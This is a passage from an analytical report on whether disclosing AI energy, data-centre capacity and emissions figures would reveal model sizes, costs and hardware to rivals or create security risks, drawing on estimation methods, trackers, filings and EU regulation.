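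The table shows the active parameters, in billions, that a rival would infer from 504 joules.

| Tokens per answer | 10¹¹ operations per joule | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 126 | 378 | 1,260 |
| 500 | 50 | 151 | 504 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 76 | 252 |

The smallest and largest estimates of active parameters differ by a factor of 50. The total number of parameters is even less certain, because sparse models differ in how much of the network they use. Epoch AI gives ratios of total to active parameters from about 3.6 for Mistral's Mixtral models to 18 for DeepSeek-V3. With those ratios, the total could be anywhere from 90 billion to more than 20 trillion.

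A competing laboratory could make a more precise estimate. It knows how many operations per joule its own chips achieve, and it can send prompts to Gemini and measure the answers, although it cannot see how long ordinary users' conversations are. If it could narrow the token count to between 300 and 600 and the operations per joule to between 2 and 6 × 10¹¹, it would infer 84 to 504 billion active parameters, a sixfold range. That might be enough to distinguish a small model from a very large one, but only if its guesses about Google's chips are right.

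Measurements on open models suggest caution about inferring a model's size from its energy per query. Yang and Armour ran 86 open models on the same seven sets of test questions, with the chips fully loaded. The rank correlation (where 1 means perfect agreement) between energy and active parameters was only 0.28 to 0.52, compared with 0.70 to 0.79 between energy and the number of tokens written. Each comparison covered models that fit in a similar amount of memory, which narrows the range of sizes and probably weakens the correlation with size. Still, two of Google's small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B, wrote nearly the same number of tokens but differed 23-fold in energy, while their names indicate a sixfold difference in size, about 12 billion parameters versus 2 billion.

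Developers can also change energy per query without changing the model's size. In Yang and Armour's tests, turning on a model's reasoning mode multiplied energy by about 3.7 on average, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit parameters cut it by about a quarter. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) adds that small batches or slow ordinary processors can leave the AI chips underused. A rival who saw only a high energy figure could attribute it to a larger model when the cause was reasoning mode, 16-bit parameters or underused chips.

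### From energy to cost

Calculating the cost of an answer doesn't require knowing the model's size or the number of tokens. Dividing the chips' energy per answer by their power gives the chip time, and multiplying that time by a rental price gives the cost.

Suppose a developer that rents H100s reported 504 joules of chip energy per answer. At 70% of rated power an H100 draws 490 watts, so each answer takes just over one chip-second. At the rental price of about $2 per chip-hour that Epoch AI used in early 2025, 1,000 answers would cost 57 cents in chip time. If the whole service used 0.24 watt-hours per answer, the electricity for 1,000 answers would cost about 5 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The energy figure matters commercially because it indicates how long each answer occupies a chip, which costs much more than the electricity.

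The rival also needs the revenue to calculate the profit margin. Suppose the developer charged $3.50 per million output tokens, the average price of Llama 3.1 405B in Epoch AI's calculation. Then 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would bring in $1.75, and the margin over chip rental would be 67%. The margin would be 83% with chips at full rated power and a rental price of $1.50 an hour, and 31% with chips at half power and $3 an hour. The cost differs by a factor of four between the last two cases, much less than the inferred size of the model varies.

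Reserve machines make the estimate less reliable, because an idle chip costs as much to rent as an active one but draws less power. In Google's breakdown, idle machines use a tenth as much energy in total as active ones. If each idle machine draws a fifth of the power of an active one, there is one idle machine-hour for every two active ones, which raises the cost of chip time by half.

Outsiders usually don't know a chat app's revenue per query either, because many users pay nothing and subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. The calculation works best for models sold by the token at a public price. For those models, a competitor could estimate how far it would have to cut its own price to hurt the developer, and a large customer could ask for a bigger discount. A developer therefore has a more credible reason to keep its costs secret than its model's size.

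Some information about developers' costs and margins is already public. Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows a chart from it comparing quarterly revenue with compute costs from early 2025 to mid-2026. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, puts the company's margin at 85%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Energy per query for a named model could still reveal more, because quarterly totals combine models that may earn very different margins.

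### What outsiders can already estimate

Outsiders can estimate efficiency from prices. They know how many operations an open model needs for each token, and because anyone can download the model and sell access to it, competition should keep prices close to costs. Epoch AI calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B on rented H100s at full speed would cost 22 cents per million tokens. The average market price was $3.50, about 16 times as much. Allowing for other costs, Epoch AI concluded that the chips ran at roughly 10% of peak speed.

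Epoch AI combined this with a guess of 100 billion active parameters for GPT-4o and estimated that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, with a range of 0.1 to 4 under other assumptions. Altman gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours a few months later. The close match may be partly luck, since Epoch AI deliberately chose assumptions that would overstate the energy, but rivals who had read its estimate learned little from OpenAI's number.

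Later estimates are similar. Microsoft researchers put a typical query at 0.31 watt-hours and a long reasoning answer at 3.91 watt-hours, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide updated in July 2026, gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

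Price is a weaker guide to a model's size than energy per query. A model that costs a tenth as much as another from the same developer is probably smaller, but *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that models with similar numbers of active parameters can sell at different prices.

Response times are more useful than energy per query for estimating a model's size. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a method that sends prompts of different lengths and measures how the delay grows. For models of at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of total size were off by about 50% on average, though the error for one 7-billion-parameter model was only 14%.

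Researchers can also estimate a model's size by testing its recall of obscure facts, since larger models tend to retain more of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fitted a curve to the scores of 93 open models of known size and used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones. Its 90% prediction bands allow for an error of about a factor of 3.2. The estimates range from about 9 billion to about 5 trillion parameters, and they are too low for models that often refuse to answer. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a similar approach with well-known texts to set lower bounds on size.

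Google's energy figure adds little to what a competitor can learn about a model's size by questioning it, but it could add more about efficiency. A rival who believed that a model had 100 billion active parameters and wrote 500 tokens per answer could infer from 504 joules per query that the chips achieve 2 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. If the size were wrong by a factor of 3.2 and the number of tokens by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of more than six. Tests of a model's memory also measure something closer to total than to active parameters, so for a sparse model the rival would also have to guess how many parameters are active.

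### Which figures would reveal more

Google's figure is for an unnamed model and an unknown number of tokens. Naming the model would let a rival combine the figure with the model's price, speed and test scores. Reporting energy per token would remove one of the two unknowns and, with the ranges in the table, reduce the uncertainty about active parameters from a factor of 50 to a factor of 10.

Energy per token can be a misleading guide to a model's size. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses a simplified formula in which energy per token is proportional to the number of parameters, and estimates 0.22 joules per output token for Llama 3.3 70B. A per-token figure would reveal a model's size almost directly only if real services followed this formula. Yang and Armour measured about 3 joules per output token for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which has 22 billion active parameters, whereas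 a rival applying the formula would have guessed about 960 billion. Part of the gap arises because the measured energy includes reading the prompts but is divided only by the number of output tokens. Sparse models like this one are also especially sensitive to batching, as *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found.

Energy figures for a standard task would reveal about as much as figures per token, because a rival could run the same task and count the tokens in the answers. Mistral came close to disclosing such a figure when it reported 1.14 grams of emissions for a 400-token answer from its assistant. It did not give the energy, so a rival would have to guess the carbon intensity of the electricity to estimate it. If all the emissions came from electricity, the answer would have used about 20 watt-hours at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, the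 intensity Epoch AI cites for French power, or 3.3 watt-hours at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, Google's location-based average for 2024.

If a developer publishes water use instead of energy use, readers can still calculate the energy if they have the conversion factor. Google reports using 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, excluding the building's energy overhead. Dividing its 0.26 millilitres per prompt by that factor gives 0.23 watt-hours, close to the 0.22 watt-hours left after subtracting overhead from Google's published energy total.

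Regularly published energy figures could reveal changes that a single figure would not. If a developer published monthly energy per token for a named model, and the figure fell by a quarter while the model's answers stayed the same, a rival might suspect that the developer had switched to 8-bit numbers. But larger batches or newer chips could produce the same drop.

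## Would data-centre figures reveal a developer's hardware, or do rivals already know it?

A data centre's power capacity shows roughly how many AI chips it can run. For many of the largest sites, a well-funded competitor can already estimate that number from permits, satellite images and the developers' own announcements. Competitors know much less about how much electricity the sites use, so they would learn something new from a published consumption figure, mainly how busy the chips are.

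### From megawatts to chips

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, which engineers call its IT power. The 10.2-kilowatt rating of an eight-H100 server works out at about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation tracks data centres, adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the total to about 1.45 kilowatts. The number of chips follows by division:

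chips ≈ IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

By this estimate, a 100 MW site would hold about 69,000 H100s. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the site could repeat that run in about 19 days if its chips worked as efficiently as Meta's.

The estimate depends on what the 100 MW covers. If it is the capacity of the whole building, the rival has to divide by PUE first. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies, which would leave power for 57,000 H100s, and 1.4 for other operators, which would leave power for 49,000. If the 100 MW is the average power that the computing equipment drew, the site probably has more chips than the formula gives, because servers seldom draw their full rated power. The heaviest training jobs that Newkirk and colleagues studied averaged 76% of that rating, and at that level 100 MW would run about 90,000 H100s.

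Power alone doesn't identify the chip. For servers that don't use Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover everything else. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts, and each might do much more or less work than an Nvidia H100. When it has no better information, Epoch AI infers the chip from its estimates of which companies have bought which chips, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For a Google site running in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips.

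A site's power use also doesn't show which developers use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms, and Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave it unsure who uses the chips and in what proportion. Power use doesn't show the split between training and inference either, so the 69,000 H100s could be training a developer's next model or answering users' questions.

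### Capacity and consumption

Capacity is the most power a site can draw, and consumption is the energy it uses over a period. Computing equipment with a capacity of 100 MW would consume 876 gigawatt-hours if it ran at full power all year. If the meters recorded 613 gigawatt-hours, the equipment ran at 70% of capacity on average. Engineers call this ratio the load factor.

Permits and photographs don't show the load factor, or how heavily a site is used, because the permitted generators and rooftop fans are the same whether its halls are busy or half empty. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help tell when a site has started operating, but these are much less precise than a meter reading.

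A rival would have to interpret the load factor carefully, because it is not the same as utilisation. Even heavy training may draw only 76% of a server's rated power, so a site with a load factor of 76% could have every chip in use. Idle chips also draw power, as they did while waiting during Olmo 3's training. A building that opened in October would lower the load factor for the whole year, so monthly figures would reveal more than an annual one.

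The load factor could still be useful to a competitor. A developer with idle chips can cut prices or launch a more demanding product without waiting for new buildings, while one with none to spare may have to turn customers away. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes falls behind it. Monthly consumption figures would help a rival work out which was happening. But Friar also wrote that more compute would have brought OpenAI customers and revenue faster between 2023 and 2025, so she had already told competitors that the company was short of compute.

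### Permits, satellite images and trackers

Much of the evidence about capacity comes from local government. Data centres usually keep diesel generators for power cuts, and because these pollute the air, the operator needs a permit that lists their number and size. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although at the largest AI sites it increasingly covers only part of that demand. Operators that burn gas on site also need permits, and their applications can include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Evidence also comes from grid operators such as MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States and reported on large new loads in 2024, many of them data centres.

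Satellite images help outsiders estimate a data centre's power use because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand outdoors. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and uses the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implied 211.7 MW.

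Few of Epoch AI's estimates can be checked so directly. Where it had another reference value, such as a known number of chips, its cooling model gave 77% to 118% of that value. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the reference data, so it may be less accurate for a new site. An estimate based on product specifications alone could be wrong by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 100 MW of IT power, that range is 71 to 140 MW, or 49,000 to 96,000 H100s.

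Combining several sources can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six sources for the capacity of Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses. They give between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It has also made larger mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

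Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. It may miss many sites below 100 MW. The database is free, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as its intended users. The research firm SemiAnalysis also sells a satellite-based model, which its customers use to forecast, follow construction and estimate energy use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

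### The Harvard study

A November 2026 study in *Nature Sustainability* shows how much work it takes to estimate data centres' energy consumption from outside. Gianluca Guidi and colleagues at Harvard examined 403 hyperscale data centres, the largest class of site, from May 2024 to April 2025. Harvard's announcement, *Hyperscale data centers' energy consumption, carbon emissions newly estimated by researchers* (Brownstein, 2026), calls the result one of the first facility-by-facility estimates.

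There was no public list of data centres to work from. Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026) reports that the researchers instead bought a commercial dataset, under a licence that barred them from publishing the sites' addresses, names or owners. They spent hours checking locations and sizes against building footprints and satellite images. They then estimated each site's electricity use and calculated its emissions from the mix of fuels on the regional grid.

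*US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the sites used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours, depending on how hard they ran. The top of that range is 46% above the bottom because the team, even with a commercial dataset and a year's work, could not tell how heavily operators used their machines, which consumption figures would show.

The team put the location-based emissions at 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 0.5% of the US total. (PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026) gives the same amount as 28.3 million US short tons.) Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity. Virginia, Iowa and Ohio accounted for about half of these emissions, and Virginia alone for more than a quarter.

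The energy range implies an average of 19 to 28 MW per site, far below the 147 MW of a single building in Abilene. Most of the 403 sites are therefore much smaller than the newest AI campuses, and the study has no figure for how much of their work is AI. It is better evidence about the cloud industry in 2024 and early 2025 than about any one developer.

Other researchers have relied on facility data. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* covers about 2,800 US sites operating in 2025 and estimates that they used roughly 250 terawatt-hours, or 5 to 6% of US generation. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* uses data from the research firm BloombergNEF on about 6,700 sites worldwide, and calculates that Amazon's cloud business emits the most. The campaign group Climate Power (2026) runs a tracker that uses data from Cleanview, an energy data firm, to score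 eight companies on whether they burn gas on site and how clean the grid is where they build.

### What the companies announce

Developers publish the most direct evidence of their total capacity. Friar gave OpenAI's compute as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. She didn't say what the figures cover, or whether they are yearly averages or year-end levels. If the 2025 figure covers only IT power and every chip were an H100, it would power about 1.3 million chips, or 0.9 to 1.1 million if it also includes cooling and other overhead. The real count is different because OpenAI also uses newer chips, which draw more power and do more work.

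The same essay gives OpenAI's annualised revenue for each year as $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. Dividing by capacity gives roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. That ratio would be very useful to a competitor for planning, and OpenAI published it to show investors that revenue grows with compute. The capacity figures are much less useful for estimating energy use. At full power all year, 1.9 GW of capacity would consume 16.6 terawatt-hours, but that is the maximum, and the essay doesn't give the load factor needed to calculate actual consumption.

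OpenAI's later announcements are more specific about hardware. In April, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had secured more than 10 GW in the United States, over 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days, though much of this capacity has still to be built. OpenAI also disclosed that it trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, on Oracle's cloud, with Nvidia GB200 systems. These details identify the chip, the tenant and the use of the site, which capacity figures cannot reveal. A rival can combine them with Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building to put a rough upper limit on the hardware available for the training run.

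OpenAI and Nvidia also named future chips when they announced plans for 10 GW of new systems. The first phase would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform and start in the second half of 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a 1.2 GW lease with SB Energy, part of the SoftBank group (OpenAI, 2026). Business partners also publish details. Crusoe, which develops the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report.

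Companies that sell shares have to reveal more about their spending. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It shows plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). By the end of June, the company had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

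Lease spending is a poor guide to hardware, though. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. If Anthropic's leases covered the full cost of construction and nothing else, $321.4 billion would pay for 8.5 GW. If they excluded the computing equipment, it would pay for 27 GW. Leases must also cover interest, maintenance and the landlord's profit. A rival would learn more about Anthropic's hardware from one site's capacity in megawatts than from this total, but it could learn more from the total about how fast Anthropic intends to grow.

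### Who would learn something new

A well-funded rival would gain little from an official capacity figure for a large site. It can buy commercial estimates, and it often rents from the same landlords and orders from the same chip makers as the developer. The financial firm Jefferies ranks the top 15 companies by data-centre power capacity, and Axios notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta hold about two-thirds of the total. Replacing an estimate of 120 MW with an exact figure of 147 MW would seldom change a rival's decision to build or cut prices. An official figure would matter more for sites that commercial trackers miss, such as Amazon's buildings without visible fans.

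Rivals can't buy a good estimate of a site's electricity consumption, as they can of its capacity. A rival would learn most from monthly figures for a site with one tenant and a known chip, such as Abilene. It would learn little about any AI developer from an annual figure for a cloud company's mixed site. Microsoft has argued in its submission to the EU that kilowatt-hour figures would guide competitors' investment decisions, and that argument is stronger for consumption data than for capacity data.

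A small rival starts with less information, so it would learn more from the same figures. It can use Epoch AI's free database but may not be able to afford the commercial ones. However, it also has fewer ways to profit from the figures, since a start-up that learns a competitor has 69,000 chips still can't buy that many itself. A small data-centre operator might benefit more, because heavy use of existing sites in a region suggests unmet demand there.

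The public would learn the most from disclosure. Residents can find a permit if they know which office holds it, but they can't buy the datasets that companies use, and the Harvard team's licence prevented it from telling them which sites it had studied. Legislators have little more access. According to Focal News, Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, told reporters that about half a dozen US senators had asked his firm how many data centres there are because they were trying to write a bill. "Why is the Senate reaching out to me and not EIA or FERC?" he asked, referring to the two federal energy agencies. Withholding capacity figures hides them more effectively from the public than from OpenAI's largest competitors.

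### Is competition the real motive?

If developers withheld environmental data mainly to protect hardware secrets, we would expect them to hide the revealing figures and publish the harmless ones. OpenAI has done nearly the opposite. It announces the capacity of its data centres in gigawatts and names its chips, but by August 2026 it had not published its total greenhouse gas emissions, even as a market-based figure, which would reveal almost nothing about its compute. Competition doesn't easily explain that. Other possible reasons are that OpenAI rents its computers and may have lacked the data, that no law had yet forced it to report, and that a large number would have brought bad publicity.

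A defender of OpenAI could reply that gigawatt announcements are worth the information they give rivals because they attract investors and customers, while an emissions total attracts neither. That may well be OpenAI's reasoning, but it would mean that the company withholds emissions data because it has little to gain from publishing them, which is a weaker defence than saying that publication would do harm.

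Open-weight developers let anyone download their models, so the models' sizes are already public. Some also publish energy or emissions data, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Google for Gemma and the Allen Institute for AI for Olmo 3. Many others don't. In Luccioni and colleagues' OpenRouter figures, models with only indirect disclosure had seven times the usage of models with direct disclosure. The developers of those with only indirect disclosure had already released the model itself or its training compute, so a wish to hide size or compute is probably not the only reason they withhold energy and emissions data.

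These figures weight models by popularity, so a few widely used ones could account for most of the difference. Open-weight developers also still have some secrets, because rivals can't tell from a downloaded model how many tokens it was trained on or how many failed runs came first. An energy figure would help them estimate both.

There is better evidence that companies publish the figures that make them look good. Amazon, which withholds its electricity consumption, reports the best water efficiency of the four large cloud companies. Google publishes some of the best energy-efficiency figures but withholds its water efficiency, on which it would probably come last. OpenAI says in its post about Abilene that the completed site's cooling system will use about as much water in a year as four average households. It gives no figure there for electricity consumption or emissions, although Epoch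 AI's satellite images show gas turbines at the site. Competition could explain some of these gaps, since companies also have reason to hide poor efficiency from customers and rivals, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would publish a site's water use and withhold its emissions.

If companies cared only about their image, they would publish less than they do. Only Meta reports the water that power stations use to generate its electricity, which makes its water use look much larger. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, told Axios that it was "probably not totally fair" to hold the companies responsible for that water, so the others may have a defensible reason for leaving it out. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also publish annual reports that show their emissions and water use rising.

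Timing is the best evidence for the competitive explanation. Direct disclosure fell steeply after ChatGPT started a commercial race, and OpenAI cited competition when it withheld GPT-4's details. But investors were losing interest in climate reporting in the same years, so the timing doesn't establish which change mattered more.

A documented case of harm would help settle the question, but one would be hard to establish. A company that loses a customer to a cheaper rival can rarely prove that an energy figure was to blame, and the companies that expect the most harm have probably never published such figures. Meta published chip-hours for Llama 3.1 and again for Llama 4, and Microsoft added figures for individual sites in 2026. Neither would be likely to do this if earlier disclosures had harmed it much. AI21 Labs, however, stopped publishing its figures after 2024, which could mean that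 it regretted publishing them or that nobody there had time to update them.

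## Would publishing energy data create security risks?

Figures for a data centre's yearly energy use and emissions would give an attacker little help. Details of its network capacity, hour-by-hour power use and backup arrangements could help more, but the public doesn't need most of them to judge the site's environmental effects.

### The industry's case

Microsoft raised security objections in early 2024, when the European Commission was drafting rules that require data centres to report their energy and water use. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by London barristers, quotes them at length. Microsoft warned that attackers who knew a site's total bandwidth, the most traffic its connections can carry, would be able to work out how much to send to "overwhelm and disable the facility". It said that attackers with traffic data more detailed than monthly totals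 would be able to see how well an attempt had worked and improve the next one. It added that they would be able to identify strategically important locations from data on electricity use and traffic.

Microsoft was also concerned about sites at secret locations that hold government data. EU law exempts data centres used for defence and civil protection, but Microsoft objected that it was unclear who decides whether a site qualifies.

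DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, made the same point about electricity and traffic data in its submission. It made the security argument in one sentence, without citing an attack. The group also asked the Commission to drop the bandwidth and traffic figures, but its main reasons were that the Commission hadn't consulted the industry about them and that they had little to do with energy efficiency.

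### Yearly energy use

A site's yearly electricity use shows roughly how large it is. Microsoft (2026) reports the electricity use of the data centres it owns in 29 locations. Its data centres in Boydton, a small town in Virginia, used 3.1 terawatt-hours in the year to June 2025, an average of about 355 MW. Those in Vienna used 13.8 gigawatt-hours, an average of 1.6 MW.

An attacker looking for the largest target could start with Boydton, but trackers such as Epoch AI's already list many of the largest AI sites.

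Electricity use is also a poor guide to which sites matter most. A developer would lose time and money if an attack stopped a 300 MW site that was training a model, but patients could suffer the same day if an attack stopped a 2 MW site that stored hospital records. Choosing targets by electricity use makes most sense for a hostile state that wants to slow another country's AI industry, and such a state probably has good satellite images of its own.

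A public list could reveal more about small sites. Epoch AI may miss many sites below 100 MW, whereas the EU's reporting rules apply to those with at least 0.5 MW of computing equipment. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that about 770 data centres, 36% of those eligible, had submitted data, which implies that the rules cover about 2,100 sites. A full public table would list their names, owners and municipalities in one place.

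Listing a secret site that holds government data would put it at risk even if the table left out its electricity use, so the whole site would need to be exempt. Microsoft was right to ask who decides on exemptions, because a commercial data centre that stores tax records alongside other customers' files might not count as a defence or civil-protection site. A clearer exemption would solve that problem without hiding the energy use of every other site.

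### Bandwidth and traffic

Microsoft's warning about bandwidth is more convincing. A denial-of-service attack floods a network with more traffic than it can handle, so knowing the network's capacity helps an attacker.

Attackers may be able to find out a network's capacity in other ways. *Network Function Capacity Reconnaissance by Remote Adversaries* (2024) shows that an outsider can estimate the capacity of network functions, such as firewalls, while sending too little traffic to be detected. Some companies publish their capacity. WEDOS, a Czech hosting company, gives its network's total as 300 gigabits per second, not counting additional protection against attacks.

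The EU's bandwidth figure also lacks details an attacker would want. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators report the combined capacity of all a site's connections, averaged over the year. The figure doesn't show which connection or firewall would fail first, or how well the operator filters out hostile traffic.

The public would lose little if bandwidth stayed secret. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) points out that the equipment handling traffic between data centres uses a tiny share of a site's power, and that this share barely changes with traffic. The Commission doesn't publish bandwidth or traffic even as national totals.

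Microsoft's worry about detailed traffic data doesn't apply to the regulation the Commission adopted, which asks only for yearly totals. Operators report by mid-May for the previous calendar year. Even if the Commission published each site's figures immediately, an attacker would wait four to 16 months to see the effect of an attack. A day without traffic would lower the yearly total by only about 0.3%. The attacker could learn more, and much sooner, by checking whether the site's services still worked.

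### Hourly load and foreign governments

A different version of the argument is that a rival state could use energy data to estimate how much computing power a developer has and to see when it starts training a new model. This might give the state months of warning about the model or help it time an attack to do the most damage.

Outside trackers and OpenAI itself have already published much of the information about capacity, and an intelligence agency can presumably learn more than the trackers can.

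The timing of a training run is harder to learn, and yearly totals wouldn't help much. Even with the building's overheads, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken little more than 1% of the electricity that Microsoft's Boydton data centres use in a year. Nobody could detect such a run from Boydton's yearly total, let alone tell when it happened.

Hourly data would reveal much more, especially at a site that one developer uses mainly for training. Chips draw several times as much power when busy as when idle, as Olmo 3's training showed, so a sustained rise in a site's power use could indicate that a training run has started.

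Even hourly data would be ambiguous, because load also rises when an operator switches on new servers or more people use a chatbot. Hourly averages would also blur many short interruptions, such as those in Meta's 405B run.

Combining yearly figures can sometimes reveal more than each does separately. Microsoft's Vienna figure of 13.8 gigawatt-hours covers the year to June 2025. Microsoft's *MSFT Austria EED CY25 Data Center Reporting* (2026), a filing for a single Austrian site, gives 25.8 gigawatt-hours for calendar year 2025. If both cover the same site, it used about 12 gigawatt-hours more in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2024. Part of the difference could come from how Microsoft counts, since the Vienna figure excludes electricity used while commissioning new equipment. A foreign government would learn that the site was probably growing, but not what its computers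 were doing.

The EU doesn't ask data centres to report hourly load, but hourly data could become an issue. A technical report for the Commission proposed that the EU's rating of data centres include the share of carbon-free power, matched hour by hour with consumption. DIGITALEUROPE opposed this, arguing that companies should be free to buy clean power in different ways. An operator could do the hourly calculation privately and publish one percentage for the year without revealing when a training run started.

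Sudden changes in AI's demand for electricity could also endanger the grid. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids by hijacking cloud accounts*, notes that AI training can cause spikes in energy consumption. Hackers would need access to cloud accounts to exploit this, and energy statistics don't provide that access. Grid operators need to know how quickly a data centre's load can change to prepare for such an attack. The threat is therefore a reason to give them detailed data in confidence, even if it is also a reason not to publish it.

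### Location, cooling and backup power

CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, reports in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) that armed forces are increasingly attacking data centres. To hit a building, an attacker needs to know where it is, and electricity figures don't reveal that. The EU database records a site's municipality but not its address. The commercial dataset that the Harvard researchers bought includes addresses, so an attacker with enough money may be able to buy them too.

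Details of cooling and backup power are more sensitive. EU operators must report redundancy, meaning how much spare equipment a site has. N is the number of components the site needs for normal operation, so N+1 means one spare and 2N means a complete second set. An attacker could use these codes to judge how many failures the site can survive.

Cooling systems may also be easier to attack than servers. Antipov (2026) reports in *Не нужно ломать сервер — хватит системы охлаждения. Найдено слабое место дата-центров*, a Russian news report, that nearly 90% of data centres' building-management systems use protocols without encryption or authentication. Detailed plans could help an intruder find and exploit such a system. The better remedy is to secure the controls. Brooks (2026), in *Data Centers Are Becoming the New Front Line of Converged Security*, calls for a security strategy that covers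 the entire facility.

Permits and satellite images already show outsiders a data center's generators and cooling units. They don't show the controls and wiring inside the building, but nobody needs those to calculate emissions or water use.

Neighbours have a reason to ask how much the backup generators run, because diesel exhaust pollutes the air. Microsoft's Austrian filing reports 20,674 kilowatt-hours from generators in 2025, enough to run the site for about seven hours at its average power. Residents can get an idea of the pollution from this figure without learning how much fuel the site stores or how its backup system works.

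US energy regulators similarly distinguish between location and design. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's rules on critical energy infrastructure information protect engineering and design details that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that only gives a facility's general location. A yearly energy total contains no engineering detail, so it seems unlikely to qualify for protection. Drawings of a data centre's connection to the grid would be more likely to qualify.

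### What Microsoft and the Commission did

Microsoft has since published some of the data it said could guide attackers. The Austrian filing, which national law requires, gives the site's name, municipality code, floor area, energy use and water use. Microsoft marked the site's redundancy, bandwidth, traffic and computing capacity as confidential. Concern about attackers might well explain that choice, but so might concern about competitors, and Microsoft gave no reasons in the filing.

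Microsoft published the data for 29 locations in July 2026, two and a half years after its warning to the Commission. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft Shares Data Center Campus Power and Water Usage*, describes the release as a response to communities' concerns about secrecy. He could not remember seeing campus-level power figures before, and notes that large cloud companies had long called such figures trade secrets.

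Microsoft may still regard figures for individual buildings as risky. Its table groups data centres by metropolitan area or regional cluster and covers only those the company owns. These data centres account for about 43% of Microsoft's electricity use, according to S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026). But the table lists locations such as Boydton, which are specific enough to lead an attacker to the right town, so Microsoft evidently considered that risk acceptable.

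Companies often cite business reasons for withholding site data. Google told the Dutch newspaper NRC that it treats the power use of individual sites as competitively sensitive, according to DutchReview's *1% of the Netherlands' electricity is used up by Microsoft's data centre*. By December 2025, DIGITALEUROPE was arguing that total energy use could reveal a site's computing capacity and customer base. None of its four reasons for dropping the traffic figures concerned attackers.

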